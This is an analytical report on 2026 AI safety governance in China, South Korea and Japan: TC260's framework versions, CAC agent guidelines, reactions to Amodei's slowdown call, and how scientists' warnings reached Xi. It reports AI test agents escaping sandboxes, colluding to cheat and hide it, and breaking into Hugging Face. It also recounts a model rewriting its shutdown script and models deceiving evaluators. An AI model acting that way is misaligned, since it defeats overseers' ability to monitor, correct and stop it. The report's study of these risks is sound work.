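Other documents are advisory. In May 2026, TC260 published a guideline on the ethical and safe use of AI that summarizes existing law and common industry practice without creating new rules. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) lists the guideline's subjects as personal information, automated decisions, content labels, algorithms and intellectual property, all ordinary concerns for a company that sells AI services.

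China has no general AI law that would override this patchwork. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader legislation, The Straits Times reported. There was no draft yet to compare with South Korea's Act, and it is unclear from Sun's remark whether a future law would cover loss of control. For now, the most specific official measures on loss of control are in guidelines.

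### The agent guidelines of May 2026

In May 2026 the CAC issued joint guidelines on AI agents, which list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines require developers to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

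Under the Chinese guidelines, a developer should be able to detect and stop an intrusion by its agent. If a company's invoice-paying agent began copying passwords from other systems, for example, the developer would need to notice, pause the agent, cut off its access and repair whatever it had changed. In the July break-in, by contrast, the victim, Hugging Face, detected and stopped the intrusion.

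These measures apply to the AI system itself, so they address the argument about loss of control more directly than a content filter or a domestic chip would. Their weakness is that the word "improve" sets no minimum standard. A developer that catches 60% of improper actions one year and 65% the next has improved, but still misses 35%. The rule on users is also weak, because users can overrule only the decisions that an agent reveals, and some models in TC260's 2026 examples hid what they were doing.

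The rule on users probably came from the framework. Version 2.0's appendix on trustworthy AI began with human control and required it at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority", a passage Sheehan and Singer quote. Eight months later the guidelines applied the same idea to agents. In September 2026 TC260 gave agents their own risk category and a nine-page appendix. The CAC oversees both the framework and the guidelines, so each may have influenced the other.

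The term "operational loss of control" is also ambiguous. In 2025 CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing. Its *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) distinguishes two senses of the word *shikong*. In the first, a machine fails to work according to its rules or people's wishes. In the second, people lose their ability to steer and manage it. A delivery robot that swerves into a wall is out of control only in the first sense if its owner can still switch it off.

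TC260 uses "loss of control" (*shikong*) both for AI that malfunctions or is attacked and for AI that escapes human control. Version 1.0 warned of "loss of control caused by improper use or external attacks" in fields such as driving and medical diagnosis, two pages before it warned of AI seizing control from humans. Version 3.0 uses *shikong* for a single faulty robot whose failure spreads through a warehouse or a group of drones. The agent guidelines list operational loss of control next to data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities, so the drafters may have been thinking mainly of agents that malfunction or are hacked. The duties to detect and block would help with both kinds of loss of control.

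### Stopping a system in an emergency

The framework has included emergency planning since version 1.0, which calls for emergency plans and drills, and for a system through which developers and service providers report threats and share information. It says service providers should report incidents promptly to the authorities. It also says developers should be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version, and organisations in sensitive fields should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident.

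Such plans suit an AI system that breaks down in a hospital or a power grid better than they suit the framework's own scenario of AI seizing control. In a table that pairs each risk with technical countermeasures, TC260 lists only one for loss of control: emergency controls for AI in government, critical infrastructure and fields that directly affect public health and safety. These controls would not cover a prototype that escaped from a company's laboratory, although it could be more dangerous than a finished product.

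The circuit breakers in version 2.0 come closer. An electrical circuit breaker cuts the power automatically when the current passes a limit. An AI equivalent could suspend a system as soon as it tried to open a forbidden connection, while one-click control would let a person stop it by hand. Both work only if the system cannot interfere with the switch. The shutdown incidents in version 3.0 show that this is not guaranteed, and Concordia AI's November test, in which a DeepSeek model sometimes tried to rewrite its own shutdown script, suggests the same. A switch outside the system's reach would be safer, such as one that cuts off the computers running the model.

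TC260 warns in version 3.0 of the framework that unexpected behaviour by models makes it harder to interrupt them and to trust safety tests. It wants laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to work as one system. Companies are also supposed to strengthen their internal procedures to detect, locate and deal with problems, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report on China National Radio's website.

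Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said in the same report that China combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. The third-party verification may be optional, since The Straits Times reported only that Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside assessments.

Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, was more candid about the gaps. According to 央广网, he said China still lacked routine professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. A guardrail test could show how easily a user's prompts can get past a model's restrictions, but not necessarily whether the model deceives evaluators or resists shutdown. Wang did not mention tests for either behaviour, though TC260 can describe both in detail.

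### How much of the framework concerns loss of control

Sorting the 26 risks in version 1.0 by main concern gives a rough measure, though a few could go in more than one row. Poisoned training data, for example, is both a data problem and a form of attack.

| Main concern | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and attacks | 6 | Cyberattacks, crime, help with making weapons |
| Technical weaknesses and supply | 6 | Unexplained decisions, faulty base models, foreign export controls |
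| Data | 5 | Illegal collection, poor labelling, leaks |
| Content and opinion | 5 | False information, "information cocoons", "cognitive warfare" |
| Discrimination and social change | 3 | Biased treatment, changing views on work and family |
| Loss of control | 1 | AI that copies itself and seeks power |

Loss of control makes up about 4% of the risks in version 1.0, compared with 19% each for data and content and 23% for misuse and attacks.

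Version 2.0 covered nearly thirty risks, by Sheehan and Singer's estimate. It gave more attention to loss of control, but also to other subjects. TC260 warned that demand for traditional labour would fall sharply, that reliance on AI could weaken people's ability to learn and create, and that criminals could use open-source models to train malicious ones. It also said more about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, a catastrophic risk from misuse.

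Version 3.0 lists 17 inherent risks. Seven concern data, and one, behaviour deviating from expectations, directly concerns models that evade people. Another is related, because TC260 warns that poor alignment during training can leave a model without a reliable grasp of safety rules. TC260 classes AI's escape from human control as a "derivative" risk, along with effects on society, culture and the environment. Derivative risks fill about two of the 48 pages in the Chinese text, and the technical remedies for them fill about one.

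The appendix on agents fills nine pages, nearly a fifth of the total, but not all of it concerns catastrophic risk. Three of the four agent risks in the main text are familiar security problems: stolen credentials, poisoned tools and corrupted memories. The fourth is closer to misalignment, since it includes agents that misunderstand instructions or drift from their goals.

Loss of control therefore still accounts for few of the framework's listed risks and little of its text, but it has moved closer to the front. The 2024 version listed it last, after changes in attitudes to fertility and education. The 2026 version includes deceptive and disobedient models in the first group of risks and warns about recursive self-improvement in its preface.

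### Two readings of Chinese AI safety

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment see the frameworks as evidence of growing official concern about catastrophic risk. They rely mainly on how version 2.0 treats weapons and human control. TC260 warned that extremists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it wanted developers to keep sensitive material on such weapons out of training data. Sheehan and Singer also emphasize the circuit breakers and the fact that human control comes first among the principles for trustworthy AI.

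Chinese specialists interpreted the document in the same way. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates because it brought existential risks into policy. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website. He wrote that the framework aims to protect humanity's long-term survival, as China Daily reported. An outside scholar's opinion does not bind the regulator, but the CAC would probably not publish a reading it considered badly mistaken.

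Sheehan and Singer believe the framework is meant chiefly for Chinese officials and developers. TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting at which China promoted a different initiative, and the first version had already led to Chinese standards. TC260 also published an official English translation and refers to international cooperation, which could suggest a diplomatic purpose. But if Sheehan and Singer are right, the passages on loss of control are not only meant to impress foreigners.

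Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, warned against this kind of optimism in the summer of 2025, before version 2.0 was released. Colville was responding to Western analysts and developers who thought China's view of safety was converging with their own. Singer had described the December 2024 pledge by 17 Chinese companies as part of "a surprising consensus" between developers in the two countries. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that China cares about the same safety risks.

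Colville argues that such readers mistake political security for AI safety, partly because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". The main evidence is the 2025 standard for generative AI, which lists violations of "core socialist values" first among its risks. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge contributed to the standard. It had been in preparation since at least February 2024, so the signatories knew about it when they promised to test their models for safety. Colville takes this as a sign of what the companies probably understood "safety" to mean.

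Sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard show its political purpose. They test whether a model treats promoting human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible forms of "terrorism and extremism". Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture. Those from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's efforts. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes but added state-sponsored ones and a reminder about national unity.

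Georgetown University's CSET, another American research group, supports Colville on the standards. Its *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* finds that the standards reflect leaders' fear of content the party dislikes, although it is unclear how closely companies rushing to release models will follow them.

Passages in the frameworks support both readings. In version 1.0, TC260 lists threats to "ideological security" and warns of AI that interferes in other countries' social systems. In version 3.0, it uses the language of alignment to discuss content control, writing that false or biased training data can harm the alignment of a model's values and lead it to produce illegal information. An aligned model in this passage is one that keeps within China's rules on speech, so a Western reader who saw only the word "alignment" would misunderstand it.

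But political security cannot explain the passages on models that disable shutdown scripts, hide their abilities from evaluators or break into outside systems for a better test score, because none of these acts involves forbidden speech. TC260 published these passages after Colville wrote, and they count against the broad thesis that Chinese AI safety is political control under another name. They don't affect the narrower claim that political control comes first in the rules companies must obey. Sheehan and Singer accept this claim, writing that control over politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules and is unlikely to lose that place. They also think that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk.

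The two concerns can also reinforce each other. Sheehan and Singer point out that AI that escapes human control would also escape the party's control. A government that wants to supervise what its citizens read therefore has its own reasons to fear losing control of AI.

On present evidence, Colville is right about what China enforces, and the Carnegie analysts are right about the direction of its guidance. Chatbot registration would be a good place to look for a change in enforcement. The standard Colville examined requires developers to refresh their test questions every month, but the questions check only what a model will say, so a model could answer all of them to the regulator's satisfaction and still disable its own shutdown script.

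## The September 2026 call to slow AI development: three reactions

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay asking the AI industry to slow work on its most capable models. China's foreign ministry responded on September 14, and a Seoul newspaper on September 16. Replies to a single message are easier to compare than laws written at different times for different purposes. But Amodei claimed both that AI could soon escape human control and that the United States must stay ahead of China, and a reader could accept one claim and reject the other.

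### The call and Trump's answer

Warnings from inside the industry had grown over the summer. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government for rules to slow development, according to a New York Times report excerpted by the translator David Cowhig (Cowhig 2026, *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). In August more than 100 technology companies addressed the misuse of AI by promising to give hospitals and infrastructure providers their best models to help them prepare for AI-powered cyberattacks.

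The September warnings were about loss of control. On September 8 the news site Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers had said out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. They did not call the threat imminent, but they thought the technology was advancing much faster than expected. The same day Jacob Coxon said he had resigned from Anthropic because neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly".

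The main evidence was the July break-in at Hugging Face, which *Why AI needs more time* (McKinney and Haggard, 2026) describes in detail. OpenAI had set cybersecurity tests for thousands of separate agents with no internet access. The agents found a way to pass messages between their closed environments, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Within hours they had worked out the answers. They then organised to hide the cheating. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others persuaded agents to give up their own tasks for the good of the group. About 700 broke into Hugging Face in search of clues that would help cover their tracks, and none tried to alert a human.

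In July, OpenAI gave a simpler motive, which was to obtain the answers. The difference matters because an agent that hides its theft of test answers is deceiving its supervisors as well as cheating, and that kind of deception is a central step in the argument about catastrophic risk.

*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei predicted a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down. The other fear was recursive self-improvement. On September 17 Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research tasks, up from under 1% in February. That figure doesn't measure how much faster the work goes, but it shows that AI systems already help to build their successors.

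Amodei proposed to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the growth of AI's abilities enough for safety measures to catch up. He wrote that this would have to happen worldwide and would need China's cooperation. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that he also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world".

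Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a more cautious pace, but President Trump did not. On September 13 he said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that companies worried about their own speed could slow down on their own, and suggested that regulation might protect the market position of the largest companies.

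These are objections to the remedy, since a person could fully accept the researchers' warnings and still think that government should stay out or that losing to China would be worse. Within days, Trump went further and dismissed the risk itself, calling fears of extinction from AI a "hoax".

### What Beijing rejected

At a press conference on September 14, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about Amodei's essay. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, were expected to discuss the subject at a meeting planned for September 24.

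Guo did not specify which fear he meant. Amodei had warned about both AI escaping control and China taking the lead, and the question to the ministry was about the essay as a whole. The words "confrontation" and "competition" fit the warning about China better. Guo's answer is therefore poor evidence that Beijing considers loss of control a myth, although some foreign newspapers interpreted it that way.

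The state-run Global Times is a better test because it covered the Anthropic researchers' warning and Amodei's essay separately. On September 10 Guangming Online carried the paper's report of the warning, under a headline calling it a "doomsday warning". The report included the researchers' prediction about this decade and their statement that the threat was not imminent. Three days later, an editorial in the paper dismissed Amodei's essay. The earlier report was not necessarily an endorsement, but the paper's attack came only after an American executive had attached the warning to a plan for restraining China. China's commerce ministry also criticised the essay, and in Stan's summary, Beijing called the plan a Cold War script.

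The plan gave China a strong reason to object, whatever it thought about AI. If both countries halved the speed of frontier development while only China lost access to advanced chips, they would face the same remaining danger from AI, but China would fall further behind. Some analysts already regard the American chip controls as a slowdown that the US has forced on China, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), which draws on interviews in The Guardian. Amodei was also asking China to cooperate while wanting to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible".

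Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told The Guardian that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it regards AI as central to its sovereignty. Gabriel Wagner, who researches Chinese AI safety, saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume, citing version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published within days of the call. Both can be right, because the Chinese government could share some of Amodei's concerns about the risk and still reject the pause.

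Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment noted that Chinese regulators had shifted their focus this year from the content AI produces to the actions it takes, which is the right direction for anyone worried about loss of control. Su thought Beijing's power over infrastructure and companies might help it respond to an AI disaster, but Wang cautioned that neither government appeared prepared for a real loss-of-control incident.

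### Chen Yixin's six risks

The day after Amodei's essay came out, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay setting out six risks from AI in China Cyberspace, the journal of the Cyberspace Administration. Chen runs the country's main civilian intelligence service. The Chinese financial site 金融界 printed the six risks in full (金融界 2026, *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战*).

| Risk | Chen's examples | Where the danger comes from |
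|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, mass-produced rumours, automated accounts | "Hostile forces" |
| Cyberattacks | AI that finds software flaws in bulk and links them into attacks | Some countries and organisations |
| Espionage and leaks | Automated data gathering, sensitive data entered into foreign AI products, insecure open-source agents | Foreign spies, careless users, weak software |
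| Unequal development | Technology controls, company blacklists, closed models | Countries that lead in AI |
| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, unclear responsibility for automated decisions | The technology itself and laws that lag behind it |
| War | AI that identifies targets and supports decisions in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran | Military rivalry |

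Foreign headlines focused on the second row, where Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He writes that they mark a new stage in which attack and defence are fully automatic and AI fights AI, with serious hidden dangers for China's critical infrastructure. Stan (2026) pointed out in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* that Chen gives no example of an attack. The models appear in only one of the six risks, so Chen blames American AI for only part of the danger, though he also attributes most of the other risks to foreigners or unnamed enemies.

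Chen largely agreed with Anthropic about what Mythos can do. An American company with early access to the model could use it to repair its systems, but engineers at a Chinese power grid lacked a tool that organisations in a rival country had. South Korean ministers also lacked access and responded by planning a model of their own.

None of the six risks involves an AI system that escapes human control. Chen warns that outsiders could take over the device permissions of "Lobster", an open-source agent tool that became very popular in China in early 2026, but an unauthorized person would then be in control. He also writes that AI has outgrown existing methods of governing technology, but his examples are ordinary harms such as bias, misuse of personal data and uncertainty over who is responsible when an automated decision goes wrong. Two months after the Hugging Face break-in, one would expect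 a minister's list of the main dangers from AI to include loss of control, so this counts as leaving the argument out.

Catherine Thorbecke also noticed, in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), that the essay does not mention human extinction and that Chen's first concern is social stability. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, goes further and argues that the Communist Party worries most that AI might weaken its political control. The order of Chen's list and his language about threats to the political system and ideology support this. But a power cut caused by hackers or a leak of personal data would harm people whoever governed them.

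Chen's essay is probably a statement of what the security ministry already thought rather than a reply to Amodei. Chen can hardly have written it overnight, because it is a formal text that explains Xi's statements under eight headings before turning to the risks, and it uses language from a speech Xi gave in July.

The second is Chen's job. A minister responsible for catching spies and protecting the party's rule will naturally list spies and threats to that rule. His main request, as reproduced by Caixin (2026) in *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理*, was for China to speed up building a system to prevent and control AI *anquan* risks. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translates the word as "security", which fits Chen's role and the article's contents. China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, avoided choosing between "safety" and "security" by writing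 "AI risk control system" in its headline.

Chen's essay and the new version of the governance framework came out within days of each other, and the Cyberspace Administration was involved in both. Yet Chen's list of dangers omits models that deceive their evaluators, which the framework covers. Officials in Beijing evidently had not agreed on a single list, and a reader who saw only one of the two documents would misunderstand Chinese policy.

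The French news agency AFP described a change in the other direction. In *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks*, published in Hürriyet Daily News, it reported that Chinese policymakers had until now concentrated on immediate problems such as deepfakes and child safety, but that the hacking ability of the best models was changing how they saw the dangers. It cited a small team of Californian programmers who said they had used AI to build a "worm", a program that spreads by itself, able to compromise millions of accounts on the Chinese app WeChat. AFP is right that cyberattacks have become more urgent, but it overlooks the 2024 framework, which already mentioned AI seizing control from humans. The worm is also an example of people misusing AI rather than losing control of it.

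### South Korea: the danger accepted, the slowdown refused

The Korea Herald, an English-language newspaper in Seoul, took the argument about loss of control seriously but rejected the call to slow AI development. Its September 16 editorial, *AI acceleration* (2026), said the concern was "becoming harder to dismiss as science fiction" because OpenAI's systems had broken into Hugging Face without instructions to do so and AI was approaching recursive self-improvement. If that process outran human understanding, the editorial warned, the makers of AI might no longer be able to diagnose or control what they had built.

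The editors therefore considered the call "worth taking seriously", but they did not expect a worldwide slowdown to work, because too many companies stood to make money and governments increasingly regarded advanced models as strategic assets. They also mentioned a commercial motive. Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and critics suspected that the leading companies wanted rules too expensive for smaller rivals. Unlike Sacks, the editors did not treat this suspicion as decisive. They concluded that the safety problem was real and that the companies should not write the rules alone.

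They argued against restraint for South Korea itself, writing that slowing down "would turn caution into dependency". The country makes excellent memory chips but trails in the largest AI models, and in their view it could not risk falling further behind the United States and China.

The editors' worry does not quite fit Amodei's call, which was addressed to frontier developers, because South Korea has none. If American companies slowed down and Korean ones did not, the gap between them would shrink. The worry makes more sense over a longer period, because limits on the most capable models could eventually stop South Korea just as it caught up and leave it buying AI from the countries that reached the frontier first.

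Instead of a slowdown, The Korea Herald proposed independent evaluators with the same access as a company's own employees, common safety standards, and expectations that governments can enforce. These remedies apply to AI systems and their developers, so the editors did not treat the danger as a problem of foreign supply, even though they based their advice to Seoul on supply. Their proposals would also go beyond the AI Basic Act.

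In *Missing questions in the AI debate*, published the next day, the columnist Wang Son-taek (2026) welcomed the discussion but found it too American and too narrowly concerned with whether AI should move faster or slower. Wang wanted to settle first who should have a voice, because people all over the world use AI and would suffer if it went wrong, while most of the power to decide lies in the United States. Wang acknowledged that Amodei had discussed global coordination, but thought users and others affected had hardly been heard.

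Wang's point follows fairly directly from the argument about catastrophic risk. If loss of control could harm everyone, then a Korean has as much at stake as a Californian, and an American company that decides how much risk to accept is deciding for both. This reasoning applies less strongly to a biased hiring program, which a country can ban within its own borders. However, giving every country a voice in decisions about AI risk would not guarantee safety, because a world assembly could still choose to go too fast.

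Wang also saw that an American solution could not work by itself. Washington fears that China will catch up if the US slows down, and Beijing has no reason to hold back while the US accelerates, so each government can cite the other's behaviour to justify its own.

An editorial and a column in an English-language newspaper do not show what most Koreans thought. The government acted more in line with the editors' advice on speed than with their advice on oversight. Less than four weeks after the call, the science minister was arguing for the new state-backed frontier model.

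### Japan: a warning without a slowdown

The most useful evidence for Japan comes from November, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi named loss of control as a danger at the French-hosted meeting. Jiji Press's account does not mention any request to slow development. Takaichi was not answering Amodei, so her remarks show that concern about loss of control had reached the top of the Japanese government, but not what she thought of his call for a slowdown.

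Japan's revised Basic Plan suggests that a slowdown would have had little appeal there, since the plan counts "AI creating AI" as progress. Amodei gave that same development as a reason to slow down. Like South Korea, Japan also has no frontier developer, so a Japanese minister who supported the call would mainly have been asking American and Chinese companies to change their behaviour.

### Who would slow down first?

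The Korea Herald compared the rivalry between Washington and Beijing to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both cooperated. The comparison is common, but it assumes that each country is better off refusing to slow AI development whatever the other does, and the researchers' warnings give reason to doubt that.

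The table ranks the outcomes for one government from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The numbers only show an order of preference.

| What this government believes | Its choice | If the rival slows down | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner of the race will control its AI | Slow down | 3 | 1 |
| | Race | 4 | 2 |
| The race endangers the winner too | Slow down | 4 | 1 |
| | Race | 3 | 2 |

In the first case the government does better by racing whatever the rival does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Trump's "whoever wins AI, wins" fits this case. In the second case the government still races if the rival races, but it prefers to slow down if the rival does too, because winning is worth little if it leads to loss of control. Its main problem is then whether it can trust the rival to slow down.

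A government that takes the argument about loss of control seriously should therefore be more willing to accept a mutual slowdown, provided it can verify that the other side is complying. Amodei's essay does not fit neatly into either case. He warns about a swarm of agents, which belongs to the second, but he also wants the largest possible lead over China, which belongs to the first and gives Beijing grounds for distrust.

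The Korea Herald argued that AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons because developers can update software quickly, the work is spread among private companies, and inspectors would need access that neither companies nor governments want to give. It therefore wanted countries to begin with testing, incident reporting and verification.

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi had already agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao Qian 肖茜, 2026). The last formal talks had taken place in May 2024, under President Biden. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, thought a dialogue should manage shared risks, build confidence on technical matters and keep competition over AI from causing a crisis, but did not expect it to end the rivalry.

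Xiao believed that the two countries were converging on the importance of AI safety, citing the heads of both Chinese and American laboratories. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, had recently spoken in public about AGI, stressing safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Puel, by contrast, had the impression that Chinese executives and leaders had kept quiet about the runaway pace of AI. The two accounts are compatible if Chinese executives were willing to discuss preparing for AGI but not delaying it. DeepSeek's December risk policy fits this explanation, since it sets conditions for releasing a model's weights but includes no call for a slowdown.

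Xiao's article appeared on September 3, nine days before Amodei's. Guo's call for all parties to work together suggests that the quarrel over the slowdown did not rule out talks. Incidents would be a sensible first topic. If an American test model broke into a Chinese power company as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, officials who had read Chen's essay would probably suspect a US attack. They would need to hear quickly, from a credible source, that it was an accident.

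## How the argument reached China's leadership: from scientists to the Qiushi essay

Chinese scientists had been warning about losing control of AI for about five years when Amodei asked the AI industry to slow down. In November 2026 a contributor to *Qiushi* (求是), the Communist Party's theory journal, made a version of their argument, writing that AI might develop unexpected goals and threaten human survival. Several of the scientists advise the government, and Xi Jinping later used a phrase from a committee that one of them chaired in his own statements.

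### The scientists who made it first

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that a small group of Chinese scientists became concerned about AI safety in the late 2010s. Gao Wen, who directed a major AI laboratory and was a dean at Peking University, published an early warning in 2021. He and his co-authors, including the computer scientist Huang Tiejun, argued that an AGI might improve itself recursively until it far surpassed human abilities. If it did, they wrote, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" unless people took sufficient countermeasures. Sheehan, who quotes the paper, notes that researchers elsewhere had often made similar claims, but he considers the paper important because of Gao's influence.

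Gao sat on several of the government's scientific advisory bodies. As of August 2024, he was the only scientist to have led the Politburo in a "collective study session" on AI, a meeting at which an expert lectures the party's top leaders. That session took place in October 2018, so he cannot have presented the 2021 paper there. The session is evidence that Gao had access to the leadership, but it is much weaker evidence that the leadership heard about an intelligence explosion. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility.

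Huang headed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research centre, and was one of several senior figures who spoke publicly about AI safety in the months after ChatGPT appeared. In June 2023 the academy held a full day of discussions on frontier AI safety between leading Chinese and Western computer scientists.

The most prestigious advocate was Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the only winner in China of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Yao had mentioned safety in talks since about 2020 and did so more often and more urgently from 2023. With two other Turing winners, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, he led the paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which appeared in *Science* on May 20, 2024, the day before the Seoul summit. The paper warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" and called on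 large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Another co-author was Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises China's cabinet, the State Council.

At a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024, Yao also signed a statement recommending red lines that developers of frontier AI should not cross. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, signed it too, two months before his company joined the Seoul commitments.

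Professors matter more than executives in how the argument reached China's leadership. American debates on AI policy often focus on company leaders, but Sheehan explains that in China, academics fill the government's advisory bodies and officials consult them when drafting policy. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* similarly argues that not all Chinese policy comes from Xi, and that the ideas of such intellectual leaders help shape it.

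### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In February 2025 some of these people gained a formal platform, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched on the sidelines of the AI summit in Paris. It presented itself abroad as China's version of an AI safety institute. Its leading figures include Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which is more modest and puts development before safety.

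The association is better described as a network. It joins existing bodies, including Tsinghua, Huang's Beijing academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, and its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represented China in talks with foreign institutes and also advised the government. Unlike the British institute, it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself, although some of its members run their own tests. South Korea and Japan gave their institutes at least some responsibility for evaluation.

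Singer and colleagues believe that the experts involved are sincerely worried about catastrophic risk, and note that the association concentrates on it more than many newer institutes do. They are less sure about the government's motives. The government probably backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions, and because the association does no testing, it puts no burden on Chinese developers. One member, a centre for industrial development under the industry ministry, had little connection with AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to represent development interests.

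For the scientists this was still a gain. They could now advise officials as the people who represented China on the subject abroad.

### From a committee's norms to Xi's speeches

Their influence is easiest to trace through the phrase "under human control". It first appeared in the science ministry's ethical norms of September 2021, written by an expert committee that Xue chaired. In October 2023 Xi introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative with a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Sheehan concludes that the initiative turned one ministry's wording into a principle endorsed at the top of the party. A few weeks later China sent a vice minister of science to the Bletchley summit and signed its declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

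That phrase is too general to show whether Xi had accepted the reasoning in Gao's paper. China also had a diplomatic reason to sign at Bletchley, because its officials feared that other countries would write the international rules without them.

The party's Third Plenum resolution of July 2024 left the same doubt because its clause on AI *anquan* was ambiguous. A follow-up article in People's Daily, the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, came closer to the scientists' concerns than the official explainer. It called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep large general-purpose models safe and controllable.

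In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brings unprecedented opportunities for development and also unprecedented risks and challenges. He did not specify the risks. In an opinion article for the Global Times, Zhang Xin (张欣) quoted the sentence and listed risks including biased algorithms, leaks of private data, lost jobs and, last, technology slipping out of control.

People's Daily printed a much fuller account on January 9, 2026, in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (People's Daily, 2026), a dialogue between its commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. Peng asked why scientists and public figures around the world had signed a call to suspend work on superintelligence. Zeng answered that the core risk was failed alignment and loss of control, because a powerful system could magnify a small error in its goals into a catastrophe. He cited experiments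 in which language models deceived people to avoid being replaced and hid misconduct when they noticed they were being tested. Peng objected that people had always eventually learned to manage new technologies. Zeng replied that superintelligence could not be compared with any earlier tool, because it might think independently and surpass human intelligence.

The party's main newspaper published the whole argument ten months before the Qiushi essay, but in the words of an invited expert.

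Xi raised the subject again on July 17, 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that "we must attach great importance to the various endogenous and derivative risks" of AI, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Endogenous risks come from the technology itself, and derivative risks come from its use. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that China must prevent misuse and ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

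In 2025 Xi had already asked the Politburo for most of these measures: monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In Shanghai he presented them to a foreign audience alongside the demand for human control. September's AI Safety Governance Framework repeats the same four measures, so the speech probably influenced the framework. But Xi did not explain how people might lose control, and a minister could use the same passage to justify anything from shutdown tests to content filters.

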